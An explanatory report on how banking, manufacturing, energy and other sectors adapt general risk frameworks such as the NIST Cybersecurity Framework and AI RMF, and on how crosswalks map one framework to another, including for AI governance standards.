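# Sector Versions of General AI Risk Frameworks: Fragmentation or Convergence

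## What a general risk framework is, and what it means for one to fragment

A general risk framework is a document that lists the outcomes organizations in any industry should reach when managing one kind of risk. Most such frameworks are voluntary. The best known in the United States is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), first published in 2014 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST gave its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023 a similar structure, and the banking, health care and defense sectors are now adapting it for their own use. The CSF went through the same process years earlier and has a much longer record.

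One outcome in the CSF illustrates the difficulty. It reads, in full, "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated", meaning that a computer system checks that whoever or whatever connects to it is what it claims to be. A bank, a hospital and a weapons supplier all need this, but their risks differ. The bank has to guard against thieves who empty customers' accounts, and the weapons supplier against foreign intelligence services. In the hospital, a system that locks out a doctor during an emergency can itself do harm.

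Each also works from a different text. The supplier uses a NIST catalog for contractors that hold sensitive government information. According to CSF Tools' *3.5.3*, an unofficial copy of one item in the catalog, the supplier must use multifactor authentication (a password plus something else, such as a code from a device) for all access to privileged accounts and for network access to ordinary ones. The hospital is covered by the security rule that the US health department issued in 2003 under HIPAA, the health privacy law. It must verify that anyone seeking electronic patient data is who they claim to be, but the rule does not specify how. Many banks use the CRI Profile, the financial industry's own version of the CSF. According to a summary of one of its items by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps security measures to known attacks, the bank identifies and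 authenticates users before they reach a system and admits only those with a legitimate business need. A company that sells the same login product to all three customers may have to justify it separately to each.

### Where the Cybersecurity Framework came from

The CSF began as a substitute for legislation. The Congressional Research Service recounts that members of the 112th Congress (2011–2012) worked on several bills to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack but passed none. President Barack Obama then issued *Executive Order 13636* (2013), which gave NIST one year to produce a framework for critical infrastructure, defined as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The framework's guidance had to be technology neutral and use existing industry standards as far as possible.

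This origin explains much of the voluntary design. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot give them regulatory powers that Congress has withheld, and under a clause in the order, no agency gained any new authority over the security of critical infrastructure. Obama instead set up a voluntary program to encourage adoption.

The order also provided for sector versions. Obama told the federal agencies responsible for each sector to review the framework with industry councils and, where necessary, to write guidance for that sector's risks. The Department of Energy's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)* describes an early example, a guide the department wrote with energy companies after the framework's 2014 release. Conflicting requirements were already a concern, and another clause gave regulators two years from the final framework to report any infrastructure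 subject to "ineffective, conflicting, or excessively burdensome" cybersecurity requirements.

### How it is built

NIST revised the CSF in 2018 and again in February 2024, when it dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and wrote the document for organizations of every kind. The current version, NIST (2024), has three components.

The Core is the list of outcomes, arranged in three levels. The six functions at the top are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. They divide into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories, each of which describes a state of affairs in one sentence. The login outcome quoted above is PR.AA-03, the third subcategory of "Identity Management, Authentication, and Access Control", which belongs to Protect. NIST warns that the Core is not a checklist of actions and that the order of its items does not indicate their importance.

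A profile applies the Core to a particular organization or group. An organization lists the outcomes it achieves now in a current profile and the outcomes it wants in a target profile, then uses the gap between them to plan its work. A group of organizations can publish a shared baseline, which NIST calls a community profile. A sector profile is a community profile for one industry, and organizations in that industry can use it as a starting point for their own target profiles.

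Tiers describe how rigorous an organization's risk management is, from Partial (tier 1, ad hoc) through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive (tier 4, continuously improving).

NIST also keeps online collections that it can update more often than the document itself. The informative references link each subcategory to more detailed standards, rules and guidelines, and the implementation examples suggest concrete steps.

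### From outcome to control to evidence

PR.AA-03 does not mention passwords, cards or fingerprints. NIST left them out on purpose. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the outcomes the "what" and leaves the "how" to references and examples. Cloudaware's *PR.AA-03*, a software vendor's page on the subcategory, lists four possible steps: multifactor authentication, minimum password strength, periodic re-authentication, and ensuring that authorized staff can still reach accounts essential to safety in an emergency. The last step addresses exactly the problem the hospital faces.

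The next step down is the control, a specific safeguard that an organization puts in place. Cloudaware links PR.AA-03 to several controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalog that federal agencies must use. One is IA-2, which requires an organization to uniquely identify and authenticate its users. Another is AC-7, which requires the system to lock an account after a certain number of failed logins. The catalog lets each organization or authority set that number.

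Authorities can also add to a control. FedRAMP authorizes the cloud services that companies sell to the federal government, and its *Identification and Authentication* sets out the version of IA-2 for those companies. FedRAMP adds that multifactor authentication must resist phishing, so an attacker can no longer get in just by tricking a user into typing a code into a fake login page.

Evidence comes last. NIST (2022) announced the current edition of a companion volume, SP 800-53A, which gives procedures for checking that an organization has implemented a control and that the control achieves its purpose. For IA-2, an assessor might read the login policy, question the administrators, inspect the settings and then try to sign in with only a password.

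Many controls can serve one outcome, each control may have blanks to fill in, and an assessor can test each one lightly or thoroughly. As a result, two organizations can both achieve PR.AA-03 without producing comparable evidence.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

NIST has no enforcement role. It does not certify products or organizations against the CSF and has no plans to start, but others can make following it mandatory in several ways.

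The simplest way to make a voluntary framework binding is for an authority to order its use. In 2017, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 13800 made the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) mandatory for federal agencies. Contracts can have a similar effect between private parties. Some companies require their suppliers or customers to use the CSF, and those that sign such a contract and then ignore the requirement are in breach.

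Examination is less visible. Regulators kept their existing authority over industries after 2013, and Obama asked them to report whether it allowed them to set requirements based on the CSF. But a regulator may not need a rule. If a bank's examiners routinely ask how it meets each CSF outcome, the bank will prepare answers in those terms. Meeting those outcomes is then a supervisory expectation, meaning something examiners look for in practice whether or not a rule requires it.

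Voluntary frameworks can also matter in court. Customers who sue a company for negligence after a data breach generally have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and either side can compare the company's practices with a widely used framework. Ohio went further with its Data Protection Act of 2018, which gives a business a defense against certain breach claims if its security program reasonably conforms to one of the frameworks the act recognizes, including the CSF. The act does not require any business to adopt the CSF.

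The contracting officer, the examiner and the judge each interpret the same sentence for a different purpose, and NIST does not decide between them.

### Four layers of fragmentation and convergence

Fragmentation means that sector versions of a framework grow apart, and convergence that they grow together. Both words are too coarse as they stand, because versions can do one in some respects and the other elsewhere. It helps to judge four layers separately:

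- Vocabulary: whether the versions use the same terms in the same sense.
- Structure: whether they arrange their contents in the same way, so that a reader can find the matching item.
- Requirements: whether they demand the same thing, down to numbers and deadlines.
- Accepted evidence: whether one authority accepts an assessment made for another. The usual name for such acceptance is reciprocity.

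An audit of four federal agencies shows how far apart the layers can lie. State governments receive sensitive data from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance programs, and from the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA). Each agency sets security requirements for the states in return, and all four drew at least partly on NIST's guidance. In GAO's *Federal Cybersecurity Requirements and Assessments for States*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared their policies in 2020 using 616 controls from SP 800-53. A few of the values it found:

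| Requirement | CMS (health) | FBI (police) | IRS (tax) | SSA (social security) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins before lockout | 3 within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | Between 3 and 5 |
| Keeping audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 |
| Assessing security controls | Annually | Every 3 years | Annually | No frequency set |

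The health and policing policies were similar in vocabulary and structure. Both required account lockout and record-keeping, and the auditors could match the two versions of each requirement to the same control in one catalog. But the specific requirements differed, so a state system that locked an account at the fifth wrong password met the FBI's requirement but not CMS's. The two sectors also did not share evidence, because none of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others.

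GAO found conflicting values in 49% of CMS's requirements, 60% of the IRS's, 61% of the FBI's and 79% of the SSA's. Those figures overstate the disagreement somewhat. The auditors chose controls in which an agency has to fill in a value, which is where agencies are most likely to differ. They also counted a value as conflicting if it differed from even one other agency's. In the table, a state that locks accounts after three failures within two hours and keeps its records for ten years meets all four agencies' demands on both points, though it pays for more storage than three of them require. But even a state that adopted the strictest value everywhere would still have faced separate assessments by all four agencies.

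The agencies' policies have since moved closer together. *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), GAO's page tracking the results of the audit, lists eleven of its twelve recommendations as implemented. The FBI, the IRS and the SSA revised their policies to follow SP 800-53 more closely, and IRS staff now check whether another agency's assessment can replace their own full assessment. The remaining recommendation concerns CMS, which by February 2026 had not documented how it consulted the other agencies and the states. GAO says only that these changes could reduce the states' burden, and does not say how many hours they have saved.

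### The case for tailoring and the case for uniformity

NIST rejects a one-size-fits-all approach in the CSF, and the basic argument for tailoring is that risks differ. A short lockout limit does little harm in a tax office but could do a great deal in an emergency ward. Laws also differ. The IRS guards tax returns under a statute with criminal penalties for disclosure. Some arrangements also predate the shared framework, as the SSA was exchanging data with states in the late 1970s, before SP 800-53 existed. All four agencies told GAO that their particular requirements were necessary.

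A sector version can also reduce variety. Before its last revision of the CSF, NIST asked the public for comments and received more than 130 responses. NIST's *Initial Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information (RFI)* (2022) records wide praise for the framework's flexibility and common language, but also complaints that its lack of detail leads to inconsistent interpretation. To assess itself, one company had mapped more than 400 of its own capabilities onto the 108 subcategories of the version then current. A profile that the industry writes together gives banks one shared version instead of the separate versions they would have if each did this mapping alone.

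Those who want uniformity point to the extra work that fragmentation creates. Of the 46 state security chiefs who answered GAO's question about burdens, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in time, staff hours and purchasing costs because of differences between agencies. NASCIO, the association of state technology officers, called the hours spent on several audits with different controls "burdensome, costly". Some critics also argue that fragmentation makes systems less secure. One respondent told NIST this, and a state official told GAO that reconciling requirements took attention away from protecting data. These accounts come from people who bear the burden, and GAO did not measure whether the states' systems were any less safe. But the agencies' claim that each difference was necessary is no stronger as evidence. GAO accepted that some requirements unique to one agency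 might be justified, and wanted agencies to document the reasons.

The two sides are furthest apart over requirements, where a difference justifies the extra burden only if it follows from a difference in risk or law, and that has to be argued for each control. The argument for tailoring is much weaker for evidence. A hospital's need for emergency access is a good reason to give it a different lockout rule, but not to test the same login server twice where the hospital's rule and the bank's agree. An authority can reasonably fear that somebody else's assessor examined fewer systems or examined them less thoroughly. The SSA now accepts assessments by independent third parties, including those of CMS, the FBI and the IRS, if they match its own in scope, depth and breadth.

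## How a sector turns a general framework into its own profile

A profile begins with a group of organizations that share a problem. They usually belong to the same industry, but NIST also accepts profiles based on a shared technology or threat. Its examples in *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Community Profiles* (2024), a set of webinar slides, include fast chargers for electric vehicles, satellite networks and genomic data. NIST has also published a profile for ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organization's files and demand payment. A hospital could use the ransomware profile alongside one for health care.

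*NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone, 2024), a draft guide for groups that want to write a profile, divides the work into four phases: plan, develop, use and maintain. It prescribes no format, and some communities write prose while others fill in a spreadsheet. NIST took comments on the draft until May 2024 and has not announced a final version on its project page, *A Guide to Creating Community Profiles*.

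Two profiles show how much room sectors have to adapt a general framework. NIST itself wrote the manufacturing profile. Banks, insurers and investment firms wrote the one for finance, the CRI Profile, and changed the framework much more.

### Who convenes it

Pascoe and colleagues suggest trade associations, nonprofits, government agencies or information-sharing groups as conveners. The convener needs expertise in the field, the standing to bring other experts together, and funding. The group also has to decide early who the profile is for and whether it is voluntary.

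NIST staff worked on the manufacturing profile with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. NIST issued the first version in 2017. *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Manufacturing Profile* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a draft for the current CSF, and manufacturers had seven weeks to comment on it.

Finance started from a different complaint, that several regulators were asking the same institutions similar questions in different words. In late 2016, a coalition of trade associations met under the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, to find the overlaps. According to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Questions Answered*, more than 300 experts from over 150 institutions took part in more than 50 working sessions over two years. State and national supervisors attended a public workshop that NIST hosted in April 2018, and the council released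 version 1.0 of the profile on October 25 of that year. Many of the same institutions then founded the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a nonprofit, to maintain the profile.

Regulators commented on the drafts, but the industry's working group decided by consensus what to do with the comments. In effect, the institutions wrote the questions on which their examiners might later rely. That could weaken oversight, but CRI says the Profile does not limit what a supervisor can review or require. A bank that has answered every question in the Profile may therefore still face more.

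### How outcomes are ranked and refined

Under the draft guide, a community first agrees on its priorities by asking what it exists to do, which activities are critical and what threatens them. It then rates how much each CSF outcome matters to those priorities, giving a reason and links to relevant standards. The ratings can be as simple as "included" and "not included", so a community can drop an outcome entirely.

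Stouffer and colleagues chose five unranked priorities for manufacturers: human safety, environmental safety, production goals, product quality and sensitive information. They wrote guidance for the subcategories across all six functions instead of shortening the list of subcategories. Most of that guidance comes from SP 800-53, and some comes from NIST's guide to securing industrial equipment.

One outcome in the CSF is that stakeholders agree on risk management objectives. Stouffer and colleagues refine this for factories by recommending an executive committee that includes both the people who run the production machinery and those who run the office computers. Under another outcome, they suggest that a company document how the need to keep production going affects decisions such as postponing a software patch. A general framework could hardly include this advice, because a restart takes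 a few minutes in many offices but can take days in a refinery.

Many of these recommendations would be hard for an assessor to mark as met or not met. The financial sector wanted text that an assessor could test, so its working group wrote diagnostic statements under each CSF subcategory. An institution answers each statement about itself and supports its answer with evidence.

When only one regulator had covered a point, the group kept that regulator's wording, and when several had, it used the simplest or most common version. This makes the document readable, but the simplest wording is not always the strictest, and a number or deadline that appears in only one regulator's version can disappear from the shared sentence.

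### How size and risk set the workload

Both profiles scale their requirements, but by different measures. Stouffer and colleagues sort manufacturing systems into three levels by the harm a failure would cause. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restore operations after an outage at several sites | Less than 1 hour | More than 1 hour | 1 day or more |
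| Cost as a share of revenue | Under 5% | Over 5% | Over 25% |
| Example industries | Plastic molding, warehousing | Car production, semiconductors | Food and beverages, drugs, utilities |

Size matters little here. A small dairy can land in the highest group because people drink what it makes.

The CRI Profile instead rates an institution by its importance to the economy. The institution answers nine questions about matters such as transaction volume and connections to other firms, and the answers place it in one of four tiers. The Cyber Risk Institute (2022) took some of the criteria from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, which uses them to identify banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. According to Vanta, a compliance software company, the tier determines how many statements the institution has to answer and how detailed they are.

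Lighter tiers spare a credit union the paperwork of a global bank. But the tiers are based on potential damage to the financial system, and thieves who get into a small bank's systems can hurt its customers as badly as they could hurt a large bank's. A lighter tier is therefore easier to defend for statements about, say, reporting structures than for statements about logins.

### The functions that finance added

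The first Profile had seven functions, while the CSF had five at the time. The industry added Governance and Dependency Management (an institution's reliance on suppliers and other outside parties), partly by turning categories under the CSF's Identify function into functions of their own. Financial regulators cared about both subjects, and CRI later told NIST that the additions had been necessary to win the regulators' acceptance.

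CRI then tried to get the additions into the CSF, with mixed results. In 2022 it asked NIST to adopt both as functions. After NIST decided to create a Govern function, the Cyber Risk Institute (2023) offered its own governance text as the basis for it. The 2024 CSF included Govern. It is hard to tell how much credit the banks deserve, since NIST had already put a Govern function into its Privacy Framework, as CRI itself had pointed out.

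On suppliers NIST did not give way. In the Cyber Risk Institute's *CRI Response to Proposed Changes to the CSF v2.0 Core* (2023), the institute proposed a function named Extend, with ten outcomes in four categories that follow a supplier relationship from beginning to end:

- planning and due diligence before signing
- contracts
- monitoring
- termination

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) argued that boards pay attention to functions, so a separate Extend function would get suppliers onto their agenda, and that decisions made early in a supplier relationship can have severe consequences later. NIST's next draft gathered much of the supplier material into one category under Govern. In its *CRI Response to Proposed Changes to Public Draft Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2023), CRI welcomed this but objected that the category mixed oversight with day-to-day operations, and asked again for Extend.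 NIST kept the category under Govern.

CRI put Extend into its own version 2.0 instead. The two documents now match on governance but not on suppliers, so a cloud company that sells to both banks and factories will find contract terms under Extend in one and under Govern in the other. A table can map one structure to the other, so this matters less than a difference in what the contract has to contain.

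### One statement, traced in both directions

A diagnostic statement's label shows which CSF outcome it comes from. PR.AA-03.01, for example, sits under PR.AA-03, the CSF's one-sentence outcome on authentication. According to a summary by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the statement requires the organization to choose login methods according to risk, use multifactor authentication where necessary, and store passwords and PINs safely. The CSF outcome contains none of these details. With them, an assessor can ask for the risk assessment behind the choice of login method, or for a list of systems that still accept a password alone.

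Going from the statement to the rules on the same subject is harder. The FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, has one relevant text on its website, federal bank regulators' joint guidance on authentication. The guidance's first topic is a risk assessment for access to digital banking and information systems, which fits the statement well.

New York's rule fits less well. According to InsureReinsure (2026), a legal blog on the insurance industry, the version in force since November 2025 requires covered firms to use multifactor authentication for all access to all information systems, and to document any substitute that their chief information security officer approves. A New York bank that took "where necessary" at face value and protected only its riskier systems, with no approved substitute for the rest, could answer yes to the statement in good faith and still break the state's rule.

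New York's financial regulator recognized the Profile as an assessment tool that satisfies two sections of the regulation, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a magazine of the American Bankers Association. Those sections cover assessing risk and building a security program based on that assessment. The login requirement is in a different section.

The statement is most useful as an index. It directs the bank to what each of its regulators says about logins, which the bank still has to read. By 2022, CRI had collected nearly 5,000 links, each connecting a diagnostic statement to one item in another document, and had rated about three-quarters of them as full matches.

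### What the numbers mean

The current Profile has 318 diagnostic statements and the CSF has 106 subcategories, a ratio of three to one. The average number of statements per outcome is lower, because some statements belong to outcomes that CRI added. Including only the ten outcomes it proposed for Extend alongside the 106 subcategories lowers the average to about 2.7.

The ratio of statements to subcategories has grown over time. DTCC, the company that settles most US securities trades, counted 277 statements in 2020, when the CSF had 108 subcategories, or about 2.6 for each. Part of the growth comes from a wider scope. *Financial sector releases major profile update tied to NIST cybersecurity framework* (Friedman, 2024) reports that version 2.0 also covers enterprise technology, third-party risk and business continuity, to match what examiners typically look at.

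Most of the additional text is not about technology. CRI tags its statements by subject, sometimes with several tags each. In the 2024 slides, 90 statements were tagged for risk management, 58 for policy management and 53 for third-party risk, compared with 28 for vulnerability management and 23 for identity and access. The Profile covers who decides, who reports to whom and how an institution supervises its suppliers much more extensively than the CSF does. Bank examiners also concentrate on these areas.

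The 318 statements condense a larger number of regulatory expectations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Vendors' summaries commonly give the original number as more than 2,500. Elevate Consult's *CRI Profile Assessment and Implementation*, a consultancy's page on the 2026 version, gives more than 3,500 and calls the result roughly an eight-to-one reduction. But 3,500 divided by 318 is about eleven, and eight to one would fit the older figure of 2,500. CRI's president said in an interview with FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing information about threats, that around 3,000 questions had been reduced to about 277 statements, which is also close to eleven to one.

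These totals are a poor measure of simplification because they depend on how finely somebody divides a regulation into separate expectations, and they rise whenever CRI maps another document, even if no bank's work changes. The number of statements has stayed at 318 since 2024. If the number of expectations did rise from 2,500 to 3,500 in that time, the ratio improved without any reduction in the number of statements. A better test would be how many questions examiners stop asking once a bank hands over its completed Profile. Slides from CEMLA (2019), an association of Latin American central banks, describe this aim as "complete once per cycle, report out multiple times".

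### Who keeps it up to date

Profiles need updating because regulations and the CSF change. The draft guide lists new laws, new threats, supply chain changes and user feedback as reasons to revise a profile, and recommends retiring profiles that are no longer useful. It leaves each community to decide the schedule and funding.

Under its standing process, CRI picks new regulations to add and maps them to the Profile, usually with the consulting firm BCG Platinion. Working groups open to the whole industry then check each affected statement, and the relevant regulators comment on the changes. CRI's license lets anyone copy its materials for noncommercial purposes but not publish an altered version, which makes banks less likely to end up with competing editions.

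| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2018 | First release, with two functions added to the CSF's five |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 2020 and 2021 | Updates, with a handbook that explains each statement and gives examples of evidence |
| 2.0 | February 2024 | Follows the new CSF, adds Extend, widens the scope beyond cybersecurity |
| 2.1 | April 2025 | Adds links to the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance, moves all links into a separate catalog |
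| 2.2 | 2026 | Adds links to the financial sector's AI framework, leaves the statements unchanged |

Version 2.1 puts the links to regulations in their own catalog, so CRI can add a new law without changing the statements, and a bank that has already assessed itself does not have to start again. But if a new law requires something that none of the 318 existing statements covers, CRI has to either link it loosely to one of them or write a new statement.

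### Why energy wrote a separate model

The energy sector, by contrast, had its own model two years before NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The Department of Energy released the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) for electric utilities in 2012 and later extended it to other energy companies. Version 2.1, released in 2022, contains 356 practices in ten domains, such as asset management and incident response. A company rates how fully it carries out each practice, and these ratings determine its level, from 0 to 3, in each domain. To reach level 2 in a domain, it must carry out the practices for both levels 1 and 2.

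The simplest explanation for a separate model is timing, since there was nothing to adapt in 2012. The two documents also serve different purposes. C2M2 measures how far a company has progressed and how well established its practices are, while the CSF describes the outcomes a company should reach and gives little guidance on scoring its progress. Utilities also had less need for a document that reconciled the demands of many regulators. Operators of the main power grid already had one set of mandatory security standards, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whereas a large bank could face several federal agencies, state regulators and foreign supervisors at once.

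The department kept C2M2 after the CSF came out. The guide it wrote with energy companies showed how to use C2M2 to put the CSF into practice, so a utility could keep its existing scores and report them in the general framework's terms. Finance started with a profile and has since added a maturity model. According to Elevate Consult, CRI now offers its members a model with which an institution can score its answer to each diagnostic statement and compare itself with its peers.

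## How crosswalks map one framework to another, and where they fail

A crosswalk is a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another. Organizations use crosswalks to assess themselves once and use the result to answer several authorities. Banks use the catalog of links behind the CRI Profile this way, and standards bodies, software vendors and governments publish many other crosswalks.

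Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, built a small program that shows how the saving should work. It checks evidence against rules and links each rule to the standards it serves. One rule on logins requires an approved access policy, the use of multifactor authentication, and at least 90% coverage for that authentication. A simulated electricity company submitted its policy, a settings report and a sample of its logs, which put coverage at 95%. The program checked this evidence once and recorded a pass under three standards: the CSF, the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme.

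Those passes are useful only if each authority accepts the test behind them. The CSF contains no 90% threshold. A New York bank with 95% coverage would pass the program's test but break the state's login rule, unless it had approved substitutes for the other 5%. The program also accepted companies' claims without checking them, as its designers found when they tried to fool it.

### How NIST describes a match

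Many crosswalks only list pairs of provisions. A table might place a standard's control on "identity governance" beside AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53, without showing whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they only overlap, so the reader still has to study both texts.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's more informative method, which anyone submitting a map to NIST's online reference program, a public collection of such maps, is to follow. The mapper first states who will use the map and why, what kinds of items it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. NIST advises against recording every faint connection, so an empty cell may mean only that the mapper left out a weak link.

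The mapper then chooses how to describe the links. One option borrows five relations from set theory:

| Relation of item A to item B | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, though perhaps in different words |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks |
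| No relationship | They do not overlap |

Each relation needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing only the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing what happens when an organization carries out each item). The choice of rationale can change the relation. For example, PR.AC-1, an outcome in the 2018 version of the CSF, has almost the same wording as its counterpart in NIST's Privacy Framework, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two intersect syntactically, but they are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents, and NIST's published map records them as equal on that basis.

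A second option is to describe how one item helps achieve another. The supporting item can be an example (one way among several), an integral part (the other cannot be achieved without it), or a step that must come first. This is often more useful to an assessor, who wants to know whether evidence for one item is enough to show that the other has been met.

Some maps also score the strength of each match. NIST included a section on strength scores in its 2020 instructions for submitters, but Scarfone and colleagues do not define one. Private mappers still use scores alongside NIST's relations. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which maps the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to a private catalog of controls, gives a zero to clauses with no counterpart, such as the one on the standard's scope. Scores make a long list easier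 to sort, but a compliance officer cannot tell from a middling score which part of a requirement is missing.

Mapping depends on judgment, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers write down the reason for each link and have other experts review a sample before the full mapping begins.

### Two rules that share an outcome

One CSF outcome, PR.AA-01, is that an organization manages the identities and credentials of its authorized users, services and hardware. Requirements in New York's bank rule and the HIPAA security rule can both map to it. New York's rule requires multifactor login, and HIPAA's requires hospitals to give each user a unique name or number so that they can track who did what.

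Each rule covers a different part of the outcome, so an organization can meet either one without the other:

| Login practice | Unique ID rule | Multifactor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each nurse has an account protected only by a password | Met | Not met |
| A team shares one account, protected by a password and a code | Not met | Met |
| Each person has an account protected by a password and a code | Met | Met |

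In the second row, the logs would show that someone on the team opened a patient's file, but not which person. A crosswalk that shows only that both rules map to PR.AA-01 would leave this out.

For *UGAF-ITS*, a project that merges three AI frameworks for road transportation, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) devised three tests to catch such cases. Two requirements pass the intent test if they call for the same action on the same thing, the evidence test if one document would satisfy an assessor who asks about either, and the strictness test if everything that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

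The two login rules fail the first test, because identifying a user and authenticating that user are different actions. Butt and colleagues would keep them as separate, linked requirements. A company that processes payments for hospitals might have to meet both, and it would save little by treating them as one. It could still save on evidence, because an assessor could check both rules in one sitting from the list of accounts and the login settings.

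### What happens when maps are chained

Nobody has mapped every framework to every other, so users often connect two frameworks through a third. NIST offers a tool that derives a map between two documents from their existing maps to a third, which the user chooses. The derived map is usually weaker than either of the originals.

Suppose that frameworks A, B and C have 100 items each and that every item pairs with exactly one item in the next framework. One expert finds 60 exact matches between A and B, and another finds 60 between B and C. Because B has only 100 items, at least 60 + 60 − 100 = 20 of them must match exactly in both A and C, and at most 60 can. Combining the two maps therefore establishes between 20 and 60 exact matches from A to C, or about 36 if the exact matches fall at random. An item in A could also equal its partner in C when neither link was exact, but the two maps would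 not show it.

The guaranteed number of exact matches falls with each map added to the chain. A third map with 60 exact matches reduces it to zero. Even if each map has 90 exact matches, only 80 are guaranteed across two maps and 70 across three.

Inexact relations can also be chained, but some combinations establish nothing:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
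| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset | They overlap, since both contain B |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

The fifth row describes the two login rules, which are both part of the same broad outcome. Even the safer rows are reliable only if both mappers used the relations in the same way. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming this, because each map reflects its purpose and its author's viewpoint.

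Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, tried to link 203 attack techniques to 73 tasks that protect the software supply chain by chaining existing maps, since no direct map existed. They found 183 maps between relevant frameworks and worked out 125 possible routes, but only 17 of these had usable data.

They then compared the chains with three other methods: asking a language model, going through a list of general defenses, and reading 106 reports on three well-known attacks. The four methods agreed only slightly, scoring 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together the methods produced 4,458 candidate links, and at least three methods supported 251 of them (about 6%).

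For an update in 2026, two researchers independently checked 437 more candidate links supported by the attack reports and at least one other method. Their judgments agreed closely (0.85 on a similar scale), but after a third researcher settled the disagreements, the team added only 79 links and rejected more than four in five. Whether a task stops an attack is a looser question than whether two requirements match, so a larger share of candidates could be accepted in ordinary crosswalks.

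### Who maps the AI frameworks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page has a dozen entries. Microsoft supplied the map from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001. INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, supplied maps to two other ISO standards, and government bodies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea helped map the framework to their own countries' guidance. NIST staff check that a submission describes the AI RMF accurately, maps it to a free resource and does not advertise a product. NIST states that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

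Crosswalks vary in detail. NIST's listed crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, matches whole functions of the AI RMF to ISO clauses, while the one to ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, matches categories. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which maps ISO/IEC 42001 to Singapore's testing framework, links a group of five controls on resources for AI systems to a single item. These tables help readers find the relevant section, but none is detailed enough to show that an organization has met a particular requirement.

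Microsoft's map is much more detailed, with at least one ISO item beside each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. But the table has no relation types, and some of the matches are weak, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may not have covered the whole AI RMF. Under one subcategory, an organization should evaluate its AI system for fairness and bias and document the results. The only ISO items beside it are about assessing impacts on individuals and on society. A company could describe in such an assessment how a lending model might harm some applicants without measuring whether it does. The ISO item on verification and validation appears beside the subcategories on reliability and safety, but not beside those on fairness or security.

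The table also mistakenly gives some codes two titles. B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 has the same problem. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard and mapped only from the AI RMF to ISO, so the table doesn't list the ISO requirements that have no counterpart in the AI RMF.

NIST's own map to the European Union's AI Act is older and broader. NIST published it in January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and the EU adopted the final version in June 2024. The map relates the AI RMF's general characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and transparency, to the proposed Act and several statements of principle.

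Crosswalks can mislead even when they are up to date. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that item-by-item crosswalks between the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act hide three differences. First, the Act is binding law and the other two are voluntary. Second, the Act regulates individual AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, while an ISO certificate concerns how an organization manages AI in general. Third, the Act decides whether a system is high-risk largely by checking its intended purpose against a list, whereas under the AI RMF the organization assesses the risk in context. A company can therefore hold an ISO certificate and still sell a high-risk system that does not conform to the Act.

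A regulator may not accept a crosswalk even if it is accurate. Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies rely on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defense. A company that followed a different framework and relied on a crosswalk to one of these would still have had to argue that the two were equivalent.

### How much the AI frameworks overlap

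In the most detailed count, Butt and colleagues broke ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the AI RMF into 154 separate obligations, then used their three tests to merge these into 12 controls. Each control followed the stricter obligation, but had to include both when neither was stricter, as with human oversight.

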